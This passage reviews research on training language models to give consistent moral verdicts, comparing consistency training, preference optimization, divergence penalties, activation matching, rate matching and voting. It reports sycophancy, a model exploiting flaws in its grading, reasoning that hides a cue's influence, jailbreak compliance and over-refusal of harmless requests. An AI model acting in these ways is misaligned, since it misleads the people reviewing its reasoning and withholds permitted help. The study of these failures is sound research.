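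BCT did not make the model less sensitive to the order of options or to rewording, and both failures matter for moral cases. It may have failed on option order because there was no explicit hint for the model to learn to ignore. There is also no clean prompt to learn from, since every list of options has some order. To test rewording, Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the answers in bits, where lower means more consistent. GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 before training, and the BCT model and the control both scored 1.10. A model can evidently learn to disregard a stranger's opinion without becoming more consistent when the ladder case is reordered.

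Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's accuracy fell slightly further. Performance dropped more sharply, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on unusual tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. This suggests that training a model to ignore part of a prompt can make it ignore things it should have used.

### Suggested answers in Gemma and Gemini

GPT-3.5 was already an old model when BCT appeared. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its extended reasoning turned off. They took their training questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard, the three collections Chua and colleagues had used. In the wrapped version, the user favored an incorrect answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice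 exam in 57 subjects, and measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested and how accurately it answered the unaltered questions.

They compared BCT with two alternatives. The first, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains on two answers to the same prompt and makes one more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the wrapped prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on "stale" targets, the answers GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced for Chua and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the share of wrong suggestions the model avoided, followed by its accuracy on unaltered questions.

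| Model | Untrained | Stale targets | DPO | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 72.0% / 60.9% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 71.9% / 77.2% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 66.1% / 65.3% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 73.0% / 89.6% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

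BCT helped all five models and left their accuracy roughly unchanged. It improved the Gemma models by 10 to 13 points and Gemini, which had less room to improve, by about 3. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its text did about equally well.

These gains look modest beside the 86% that Chua and colleagues reported, partly because of how Irpan and colleagues measured them. Even a model that ignored the user's suggestions would sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of unaltered questions wrong. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one about 13% of the time, so the best score it could reach by ignoring suggestions is about 87%. Correcting for this in all five models suggests that BCT removed roughly 30% to 45% of the suggestion's effect, which is still well short of the result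 on GPT-3.5.

The test also doesn't show whether the models learned to ignore users' suggestions or to reject them all. As Irpan and colleagues describe them, both the training prompts and the test prompts had the user favour a wrong answer, so either strategy would have scored equally well. Including correct suggestions in the test would distinguish the two.

DPO produced the most uneven results. It was clearly the best method for the smallest model, but it left Gemini 13 points worse at resisting suggestions than before training. Irpan and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so its two responses usually reached the same answer. Most of DPO's training would then have lowered the probability of good answers.

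The stale targets hurt Gemini most, lowering its accuracy by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues attribute this to training a capable model on a weaker model's answers. That explanation fits Gemini well but the other models less well, since Gemma 2 27B lost no accuracy when trained on the same targets. For each method, Irpan and colleagues report only the best run from a search over learning rates, so the margins of error on these figures, roughly one point, don't cover variation between training runs. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, averaged eight runs.

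### Copying the reasoning along with the verdict

When the target includes reasoning, BCT trains the model to argue as though the cue were absent. Chua and colleagues wanted this because a biased model often argues persuasively for the answer the user suggested without mentioning the suggestion. They read 971 of the models' answers to MMLU questions. The share of GPT-3.5's answers with biased reasoning that was internally coherent and supported the final choice fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after BCT. Human reviewers find such arguments especially hard to catch, so a method that reduces them without labels is useful.

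Training on answers without reasoning gave most of the benefit. It still reduced the bias from untrained cues by 30% in answers where the model did reason. A moral training set built this way would take much less computation to produce, since each target could be a one-word verdict instead of a page of argument.

Imran and colleagues applied BCT to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using prompts that contained an argument for a wrong answer, and tested the models on very hard expert questions. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue on both models. Across five other cues, it helped Llama but produced no average improvement in GPT-OSS, mainly because one cue became more influential. BCT also had a drawback. On questions where a cue had moved the model to the wrong answer it favoured, both models mentioned the cue less often than before training.

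This is because the training targets come from clean prompts, which have no cue to mention, so the loss penalizes any mention of the cue. In the ladder case, a model trained this way might adopt the stranger's verdict and defend it with a principle about confidentiality. Before training, its reasoning might at least have mentioned the stranger, and a reader would have known to discount it.

Imran and colleagues propose rewarding the model for giving each answer equally often on both prompts, whatever it writes before answering. In their tests, this matched or beat BCT on cues not used in training and mostly preserved the model's mentions of the cue. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but required 128 sampled answers to each version of each question.

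### Whose answer becomes the target

BCT treats the clean answer as the right one to copy. Suppose "permissible" is the better verdict on the ladder case, and the model gives it 20% of the time on the clean prompt and 70% of the time on a wrapped one. BCT will push the 70% down towards 20%, making the model more consistent across the two versions but wrong more often.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training assumes the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models they had deliberately made sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic already. Sycophancy rose by 10 points on average after BCT, but the direction of the change varied between runs and the increase was not statistically significant. A developer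 can filter out bad clean answers before training, by checking them against a key if the questions are factual. For moral cases, the developer would have to supply moral verdicts to filter by, which self-generated targets were supposed to make unnecessary.

For many moral pairs, it isn't obvious which version is the clean one. A stranger's guess is plainly an addition to the ladder case, but the first-person and third-person versions are two ways of telling it, and each contains a cue. Suppose the model answers "permissible" with probability 0.6 on the first-person version and 0.45 on the third-person version. Training it to copy its first-person answers on both versions would make "permissible" the more common verdict, while training it to copy its third-person answers would make "wrong" more common, and the two resulting models would be equally consistent.

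To avoid choosing a reference version, Imran and colleagues suggest pulling every version towards the average rate, which is 0.525 here, or towards the lowest. All their experiments used a clean prompt as the reference, so they have not tested averaging. Averaging treats both versions equally, but it assumes that they are equally good guides to the right verdict. If the third-person version gives a better verdict because it leaves less room for flattery, averaging loses half of that advantage.

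A developer can also take a majority vote over several answers to the same prompt. If "permissible" has a probability of 0.6, a vote over five answers returns it 68% of the time, and a larger vote returns it more often. The training targets therefore vary less than single samples would. But if the model's usual verdict is wrong, voting also makes that mistake more common in the training data.

### Paraphrased instructions with a reference answer

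With human labels, training doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) combined human labels with paraphrases in two stages. Their data covered hundreds of language tasks, such as classifying a text or writing a title for it, and included reference answers.

In the first stage, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to reword each task's instruction. They then fine-tuned on the reworded instructions, keeping the reference answers unchanged. In the ladder case, this would mean training on both the original and the reordered version with the same human verdict.

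In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered ten paraphrases of each instruction and then graded its own answers. An answer of the wrong type scored 0, an answer of the right type but with the wrong content scored 1, and a correct answer scored 2. Each training pair set an answer that scored 2 against one that scored less. For each pair, the ranking loss was

max(0, log p(worse answer) − log p(better answer)),

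which is zero once the better answer is the more probable of the two. They added the usual fine-tuning loss on the highest-scoring answer.

The grading prompt includes the reference answer, so the grades that Zhao and colleagues call consistency rewards mostly measure correctness. The model doesn't compare the answers with one another, but correct answers agree because every paraphrase has the same reference. If all ten answers to the ladder case are "wrong" but the reference is "permissible", none scores 2 and the second stage has no pair to learn from.

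They tested the models on 56 tasks kept out of training, with ten phrasings of each instruction. GPT-4 judged whether the answers to different phrasings agreed. The table gives the share of answer pairs that agreed.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
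| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

GPT-4 scored 83.0%, so the full method brought small models from 2023 close to the best model then available. But ordinary fine-tuning, without any paraphrases, produced most of the gain in Llama 2 7B. Paraphrasing the instructions added 1 to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and the ranking stage added another 1 to 5. With the total training data fixed, results improved up to ten phrasings per task and then declined, because more phrasings left fewer distinct examples of each task.

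Reference answers can go out of date, a problem that Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness. If a developer revises its guidelines on breaking confidences, every verdict written under the old guidelines trains the model on an outdated policy. Targets that the current model generates follow the new guidelines automatically, provided the model has already learned them.

### Borrowing answers from a stronger model

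Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used GPT-4 to produce consistent answers and then trained smaller models on them. In *chain of guidance*, a sequence of prompts, GPT-4 first writes four paraphrases of a question and answers each one separately. It then shortens every answer to a word or two. Finally, for each paraphrase, it picks the best answer from a list of all the short answers and the known answer to the original question.

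The sequence raised agreement even before training. Raj and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether one answer implied another, and averaged its scores over all pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-4's score rose from 48% to 90%. Part of that rise comes from the answer format, because short answers chosen from the same list will match more often than sentences written from scratch.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on the results in two ways. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts all the weights, while *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional weights. The first training set came from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

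On held-out TruthfulQA questions, fine-tuning with chain of guidance raised Llama 3's agreement score from 21.6% to 27.0% using LoRA and to 53.1% using full fine-tuning. The claim that training more than doubled consistency is based on the full fine-tuning result. However, full fine-tuning without chain of guidance reached 50.1%, so about nine-tenths of that improvement didn't depend on the new method. Chain of guidance made a larger relative difference with LoRA, where fine-tuning without it reached only 23.6%.

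Full fine-tuning also transferred better. Raj and colleagues tested the models trained only on TruthfulQA on three other collections: HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, CommonsenseQA, and AmbigQA, whose questions look alike but can have different answers. Full fine-tuning produced clear gains on all three, while LoRA made Llama 3 slightly more consistent and Llama 2 slightly less. Raj and colleagues still recommend LoRA, because full fine-tuning did more harm to other abilities, particularly school mathematics, and with a larger training set it left some models unusable for several other tasks.

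Agreement also rose more than correctness. Human reviewers labelled Llama 2's answers before and after LoRA training with chain of guidance. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, and the share of answer pairs in which both answers were correct rose from 32.6% to 34.7%, while the agreement score rose by nearly five points. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the new agreement was probably on wrong answers or on a common style.

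The strength of the teacher mattered. When Llama 3 was trained on answers it had produced itself through chain of guidance, its score reached 22.5%, barely above its starting point, compared with 27.0% when it was trained on GPT-4's answers. Africa and Mani found the opposite in a different setting. They trained a small model to exploit flaws in how its work was graded, then tried to suppress this behavior with consistency training. Mixing in answers from the small model's original version helped, but mixing in those from a much larger model made the training less effective. A stronger teacher may give better answers in a style that the smaller model has trouble learning.

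A stronger teacher is also harder to define for moral cases than for factual questions. GPT-4 was right about common misconceptions more often than Llama 3 because it had more factual knowledge, but such knowledge doesn't settle whether loyalty to a colleague outweighs the colleague's safety. A developer who copies a larger model's verdicts also copies its moral outlook, including any tendency to give promises too little weight.

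### Building a moral training set

None of these experiments was designed to train moral verdicts. Most of their questions had a correct answer, and the suggestions the models learned to resist were factual mistakes. MMLU includes three subjects on ethics, but Irpan and colleagues report only the overall score. The gains are evidence that fine-tuning can make a model disregard a hint, but they don't show how many moral verdicts would stop flipping.

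A moral training set needs separate pairs for each kind of change that the developer cares about, such as sentence order, point of view and outside opinions, because training on suggestions did not improve consistency under rewording. The opinions should favour each verdict equally often. Around 2,000 pairs may be enough, judging by Imran and colleagues' experience and by a test in which Chua and colleagues mixed 2,000 examples into 100,000 and kept nearly all the benefit. The pairs also need checking, because Zhao and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of their automatic paraphrases failed to preserve the meaning. At that rate, a set of 2,000 would contain 100 to 140 faulty pairs.

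The set should also contain contrast pairs, but self-generated targets are of limited use for them. The developer would sample the model's answer to the promotion version of the ladder case and train on it, with and without the stranger's guess. If the model already judges the two motives differently, this helps preserve the distinction. If it answers "permissible" to both, as GPT-4o-mini might after missing the difference between shaving an elder and shaming him, the targets will be the same and training will reinforce the error. Teaching the model a distinction it doesn't yet make requires a verdict from another source.

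## Penalizing disagreement in the training loss

A penalty for disagreement compares the model's probabilities on two versions of a case, whereas fine-tuning on pairs trains the model to copy one answer at a time. The penalty doesn't need either version's answer as a target, so it suits pairs like the first-person and third-person ladder cases. The developer weights the penalty by λ and adds it to a *task term*, which is small when the model gives the desired answers.

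### From distorted images to paraphrased facts

Researchers first used such penalties to classify images with few labels. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a small shift, so a network should classify both copies alike. Checking this doesn't require a label. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) penalized differences between a network's predictions over several passes of the same image. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) used the squared difference between two passes. With 4,000 labelled images of ten kinds of object, and many more unlabelled ones, this penalty cut the error rate from 35% to 12%.

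Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, extended the method to text by translating each passage into French and back to get a paraphrase. With only 20 labelled film reviews, their classifier misclassified 4.2% of test reviews, fewer than the previous best model, which had learned from 25,000. They explain this with a graph that links every text to its possible paraphrases. A label on one text spreads along the links to every text connected to it, so a few labels can cover many texts. The explanation assumes that every paraphrase keeps the correct label. If a careless rewrite linked the original ladder case to the promotion version, the verdict on one would spread to the other.

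This early work used consistency to improve accuracy, while Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made consistency itself the goal in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They asked BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, for the same fact in several phrasings, such as "Albania shares border with" and "Albania borders with". They penalized differences in the model's probabilities between every pair of phrasings, and used BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words as the task term. They trained on three kinds of fact and tested on 25 others.

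| Training | Consistent | Correct | Consistent and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Task term and penalty | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Task term only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Penalty only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| No model, always the most common answer | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The full loss raised consistency by 5.8 points, but the task term alone accounts for 2.7 of them. Training on the penalty alone gave by far the most consistent model, but that model was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues then trained the improved model and ordinary BERT to answer questions about a passage. When they paraphrased the questions, the improved model did no better than ordinary BERT.

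### The penalty on the ladder case

The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8 on the original ladder case and 0.4 on the third-person version. The divergence depends on which version comes first:

KL(original, third person) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33

KL(third person, original) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

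Averaging the two gives 0.36 and treats the versions equally. The penalty falls to zero whenever the two probabilities match, whether at 0.6, 0.05 or 0.99.

The task term determines which of these gives the lowest total loss. If the reference verdict is "permissible", the task term for the pair is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 ≈ 1.14, and with λ = 1 the total loss is 1.50. Moving both probabilities to 0.1 or both to 0.95 would remove the penalty, but the total loss would rise to 4.61 in the first case and fall to 0.10 in the second.

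A smaller penalty doesn't always mean fewer flips. If the model always gives its more probable verdict, a pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for the same verdict flips, but its average divergence is only 0.02. A pair at 0.95 and 0.70 doesn't flip, but its divergence is 0.26, thirteen times as large. Elazar and colleagues would have preferred to penalize flips themselves, but they used probabilities because the top answer changes abruptly, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly. The penalty is therefore largest for wide gaps in probability, while many moral flips probably come from close cases, so a developer should track the flip rate separately.

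### Preventing a single answer to every case

A model that calls everything "permissible" never disagrees with itself, and training can quickly produce such a model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a model to give the same yes-or-no answer to paraphrased questions about chest X-rays. With the average KL divergence as the only loss, the model was answering "Yes" to every question within one pass through the training data.

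They then added an equally weighted task term based on the correct answers and trained on 500 pairs. On 158 test questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from another collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. The baseline in these comparisons is the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from the correct answers alone. But giving the task term more weight made the consistency gains smaller, which suggests that the penalty contributed.

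Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement can collapse in the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own samples. It eventually answered 0 to unrelated problems, even when its written reasoning had reached the correct result. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse to one stock answer. A collapse can also be harder to reverse than to prevent. In some experiments in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus for exploring other answers prevented collapse but was too weak to reverse one that had already happened.

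Including a task term in the loss is the most direct safeguard. For moral cases, this term needs verdicts that someone will defend, although Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a few labelled cases might be enough to train on many unlabelled pairs. The timing of the penalty also matters: Laine and Aila started it at zero and raised it slowly over 80 passes through the data, because a faster increase often left their network unable to classify anything.

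A *frozen reference* needs no labels. The developer keeps a copy of the original model and penalizes the new model when its answers differ from the copy's. This prevents the new model from answering "permissible" in every case, unless the original already did, but it also preserves the original's mistakes. The copy has to stay frozen throughout training. Xie and colleagues instead used a copy of the current weights as the target, which keeps each training step from adjusting the target but lets the target drift from one step to the next. They relied on labelled examples to prevent this drift.

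Contrast pairs are a third safeguard. *Few-shot Text Classification with Dual Contrastive Consistency* (2022) takes a similar approach, matching each text with its back-translation and treating the other texts in the batch as negative examples. Those negatives are chosen at random, so they teach the model much less about motive than the promotion version of the ladder case would. A moral version could add a loss unless the probability of "permissible" is at least, say, 0.2 higher on the original than on the promotion version. Reviewers would then only have to agree that the disclosure in the promotion version is harder to justify, which is easier than agreeing on a verdict for each case.

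### Matching activations

The penalty can also apply to the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each word or word fragment every layer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the model to produce the same numbers on a wrapped prompt as on the clean one:

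loss = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped) − sg[h₀(clean)]‖².

Here h is the residual stream at text position t and layer l in the model under training, and h₀ is its counterpart in the untrained model. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared differences. The symbol sg, a *stop-gradient*, means that what follows is treated as a constant, so the clean activations are a fixed target and the model can't lower the loss by making its activations the same for every prompt.

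The two prompts differ in length, so their positions don't line up one to one. Matching all positions made training unstable, and Irpan and colleagues used only the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end. That stretch is the whole ladder case if a stranger's guess comes before it, but only the markers that close the prompt if the guess comes after. The original version shares "was afraid he would fall. Was that permissible?" with the third-person version, but only the closing question with the reordered one. ACT is therefore well suited to a cue at the start of a prompt but poorly suited to most rewordings.

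Before training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, about what it could achieve by ignoring suggestions entirely. Copying a single layer raised the rate to only 65%. Training the model to produce the clean activations itself (ACT) raised it to 64%, less than half of the possible improvement.

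ACT performed about as well as BCT. Three of the four Gemma models avoided slightly more wrong suggestions with ACT than with BCT, by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and the fourth avoided slightly fewer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT improved this measure by less than a point and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while BCT improved it by three points and lowered accuracy by about one. The two methods seem to work differently, since BCT made the clean and wrapped activations less alike, and ACT barely changed the probability of the clean answer's text.

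The difference was clearer on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to fulfil harmful requests. On one test, BCT cut Gemini's compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But after BCT, Gemini answered only 73% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98%, while after ACT it still answered 95%. A similar side effect in moral judgment would be that a model trained to ignore a stranger's opinion also ignores the narrator's motive.

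### Attention patterns, MLP states and transfer

Each layer has two main parts: *attention*, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which then processes the result at each position. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a penalty for each part. The MLP penalty is one minus the cosine similarity of the clean and wrapped MLP states, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The attention penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Both penalties use the untrained model's response to the clean prompt as a fixed target.

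They compared the methods on five models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The first two result columns show how much of a user suggestion's effect remained after training. The last column shows how often models sided with the user on an Anthropic benchmark, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Method | What it matches | Effect left on MMLU | Effect left on held-out training questions | Sycophancy on Anthropic's benchmark |
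|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | Answer text | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| ACT | Residual stream | 3% | 4% | 80% |
| MLP | MLP states | 10% | 19% | 84% |
| Attention | Attention patterns | 8.5% | 1.9% | 84% |

BCT's near-failure on MMLU is surprising because the method clearly helped in two earlier studies. BCT had no effect on Gemma 3 4B in this comparison, but Irpan and colleagues measured a 12-point gain with the same model. They searched for the best learning rate for each method, so the BCT models in the newer comparison may not have trained enough. The table is therefore better evidence that activation penalties work than that BCT doesn't.

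The last column is the most relevant to moral verdicts. It covers Anthropic's questions, in which a user asks for an opinion on a subject such as politics or philosophy, usually after describing their own views. Methods that almost eliminated the effect of a suggested exam answer left most of the sycophancy on these questions in place. Training a model to ignore a suggested answer evidently doesn't teach it to ignore what the user has said about themselves.

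Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one failure reduces others. *Frustration* means distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work. *Prefilling* means starting the model's reply with compliant words, and its column shows how much this raises compliance with harmful requests. Lower is better in every column.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Harmful compliance | Frustration | Prefilling |
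|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks appears to have more than halved sycophancy, but it did not reduce harmful compliance, its intended target. The size of the drop in sycophancy is uncertain because the sycophancy column may mix raw rates with shares of the starting value. The 0.04 matches a raw rate that Gautam and colleagues give elsewhere for this model, which would be about 0.15 as a share of the starting value.

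The harm in the last row is easier to interpret. A model that had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure complied with far more harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. Moral cases could easily need opposite corrections, since a model should ignore a stranger's guess about the ladder case but take into account a stranger's report that the ladder was only two feet high.

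The activation methods also couldn't correct for prefilling. A language model reads from left to right, so later words can't change its activations on earlier text. Activations on the shared prompt were therefore identical with and without the prefilled words, which left no difference to penalize. BCT eliminated the effect of prefilling in the models trained for that purpose.

### Matching rates instead of answers

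BCT discourages a model from mentioning a cue that still influences it, because the clean answers the model learns to copy never mention the cue. Activation matching may do the same, since it makes the model process the wrapped prompt as if the cue were absent. *Rate matching*, Imran and colleagues' alternative, compares only how often the model gives a verdict.

The developer samples N answers to each version and calculates the share p that have a chosen property, such as the verdict "permissible". Each answer to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

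r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p_ref is the share on the clean prompt and T is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 60% of the time on the clean ladder case and 30% of the time after a stranger's guess. A "permissible" answer to the wrapped prompt earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a "wrong" answer earns 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09. Training makes "permissible" more frequent, and the rewards shrink to zero as its share approaches 60%. If the share overshoots to 80%, "permissible" earns −0.04 and training pushes it back down. A majority-vote reward, by contrast, is highest when every answer agrees, which is why it can drive a model to unanimity.

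In the experiments described earlier, rate matching did at least as well as BCT on untrained cues, and the models continued to mention those cues. But BCT reduced the trained cue's influence more than rate matching did, and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned that cue less often after rate matching than before training.

Part of the drop in mentions after BCT could be an artefact of how Imran and colleagues counted them. They counted mentions only in answers that had switched to the option the cue favoured. Because they sampled one answer per prompt on very hard questions, some switches were random, and a model wouldn't be expected to mention a cue that didn't affect its answer. If training removes the switches that a cue causes, a larger share of the remaining switches are random, so mentions become rarer even if the model isn't concealing the cue's influence. But rate matching also reduced cue-driven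 switches without a similar drop in mentions, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Rate matching needs more protection against drift on moral cases than it had in these experiments. The clean rate comes from the current model, so it can drift during training. Imran and colleagues considered this unlikely because the suggested option was a random wrong answer, which no general preference could favour. But a general preference could favour one verdict when every case has the same two options, "permissible" and "wrong". If the stranger always guessed "wrong", training could make "permissible" more common on all prompts, including clean ones. It would be sensible here to add the optional anchor reward that Imran and colleagues describe, which ties each clean rate to its starting value. For verdicts with more than two options, such as the division of blame in a conflict, they suggest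 matching the rate of each option and adding up the rewards.

### When to use a penalty

Supervised pairs are preferable when a developer has verdicts worth teaching. They are simpler, work through an ordinary fine-tuning service, and can correct a verdict that is wrong on both versions. A penalty on the probabilities makes more sense when people agree that two versions deserve the same verdict but disagree about which verdict, or when labelled cases are scarce and unlabelled pairs are plentiful. The penalty works best with one-word verdicts, because if a model reasons first, its verdict probability changes with the reasoning and there is no single probability to compare.

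In that situation, rate matching is the better choice, especially if people will read the reasoning to find out what influenced the verdict. Activation matching requires access to the model's internals and a cue that comes before the text the two prompts share. It could help when an unrelated story is placed before a moral case, but it is of little use when the case itself is rewritten.

Nobody appears to have published a test of divergence penalties, activation matching or rate matching on paired moral verdicts. The closest training experiment, by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, used dilemmas from literature but rewarded the model based on its own judgments instead of penalizing disagreement. Their tests could also be used to evaluate a penalty. They checked whether verdicts on 1,267 moral scenarios stayed the same when the options were reversed, and whether the model sided with the narrator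 in 1,391 requests for everyday advice. A model that always gave the same verdict would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if that verdict favoured the narrator.

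## Combining several answers when the model responds

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still ask it the same question several times and take a majority vote. This makes the verdict on a single prompt more consistent, but it can make the verdicts on two versions of a case disagree more often.

### Voting on a single prompt

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), mainly for arithmetic and commonsense questions. The model answers the same prompt N times at a temperature above zero, reasoning each time, and the most common final answer is chosen. The method assumes that many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while mistakes are spread over many wrong ones. This assumption is less helpful for moral cases with only two possible verdicts, because all mistakes give the same wrong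 verdict, and a misleading detail in the prompt can push most of the samples the same way.

Suppose the model calls the original ladder case "permissible" with probability 0.6 and the third-person version "permissible" with probability 0.4. The table shows how often two votes agree.

| Answers per vote | Two votes on the same version | One vote on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
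| 15 | 66% | 34% |
| 51 | 86% | 14% |

A vote over 15 answers returns "permissible" if at least eight of them do, which happens with probability 0.787 on the original and 0.213 on the third-person version. Two votes on the original agree 0.787² + 0.213² = 66% of the time, while votes on different versions agree 2 × 0.787 × 0.213 = 34% of the time. With enough answers per vote, the model would almost always repeat its verdict on each version, but the two versions would almost always get opposite verdicts.

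Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps when both versions of a case favor the same verdict. If the probabilities of that verdict were 0.6 and 0.7, agreement across versions would rise from 54% with single answers to 76% with 15-answer votes. The effect on the overall flip rate depends on how many pairs favor opposite verdicts, which a developer can estimate by sampling answers to both versions of a few hundred cases. Voting may also have little noise to remove, since repeated runs mostly agreed in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests.

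Lowering the temperature has a similar limitation. In 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues asked models 500 moral questions, each five times in the same words and then in five paraphrases. At lower temperatures, answers to the identical question became more consistent, but answers to the paraphrases hardly changed. We would expect this if a lower temperature made some pairs of verdicts more alike and about as many less alike. However, their metric, SaGE, scores the similarity of free-text answers, so the result may reflect the models' explanations more than their verdicts. Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that sampling methods cannot fix inconsistency, but they varied only the temperature and did not test voting.

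### Pooling answers to several versions

To pool votes across versions of a question, the system takes the version the user submits, writes the others, samples answers to each, and returns the most common verdict overall.

Suppose the probability of "permissible" is 0.7 on the original and 0.4 on the third-person version. If two users each submit a different version and get a majority vote of 15 answers to it, their verdicts agree only 24% of the time. If each user instead gets a vote that pools 15 answers to each version, the expected share of "permissible" is 55% for both users, and their verdicts agree about 60% of the time. The remaining disagreement is sampling noise, so it shrinks as the pool grows. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, they average one half, and a pooled vote is equally likely to go either way. Pooling still removes the effect of wording in this case, but the model's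 answers favor neither verdict overall.

Getting 15 answers for each of five versions requires 75 answers, plus the work of writing and checking the versions. The developer's choice of how many versions of each kind to include can also decide the verdict. If the probability is 0.7 for first-person versions and 0.4 for third-person versions, a pool of four first-person versions and one third-person version averages 0.64, while the reverse mix averages 0.46. Two users get the same pool only if the system can produce the same versions from either user's wording, and rewriting can't restore a detail that a user left out.

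An experiment in *Do large language models rank moral values?* illustrates how pooling answers can hide the effect of the order in which options appear. Five models, including GPT-5.2, read pairs of short scenes, each violating a different moral principle, and chose the worse violation. The models saw six sets of scenes, of decreasing severity, with every pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of seven principles. But reversing the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set of scenes, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

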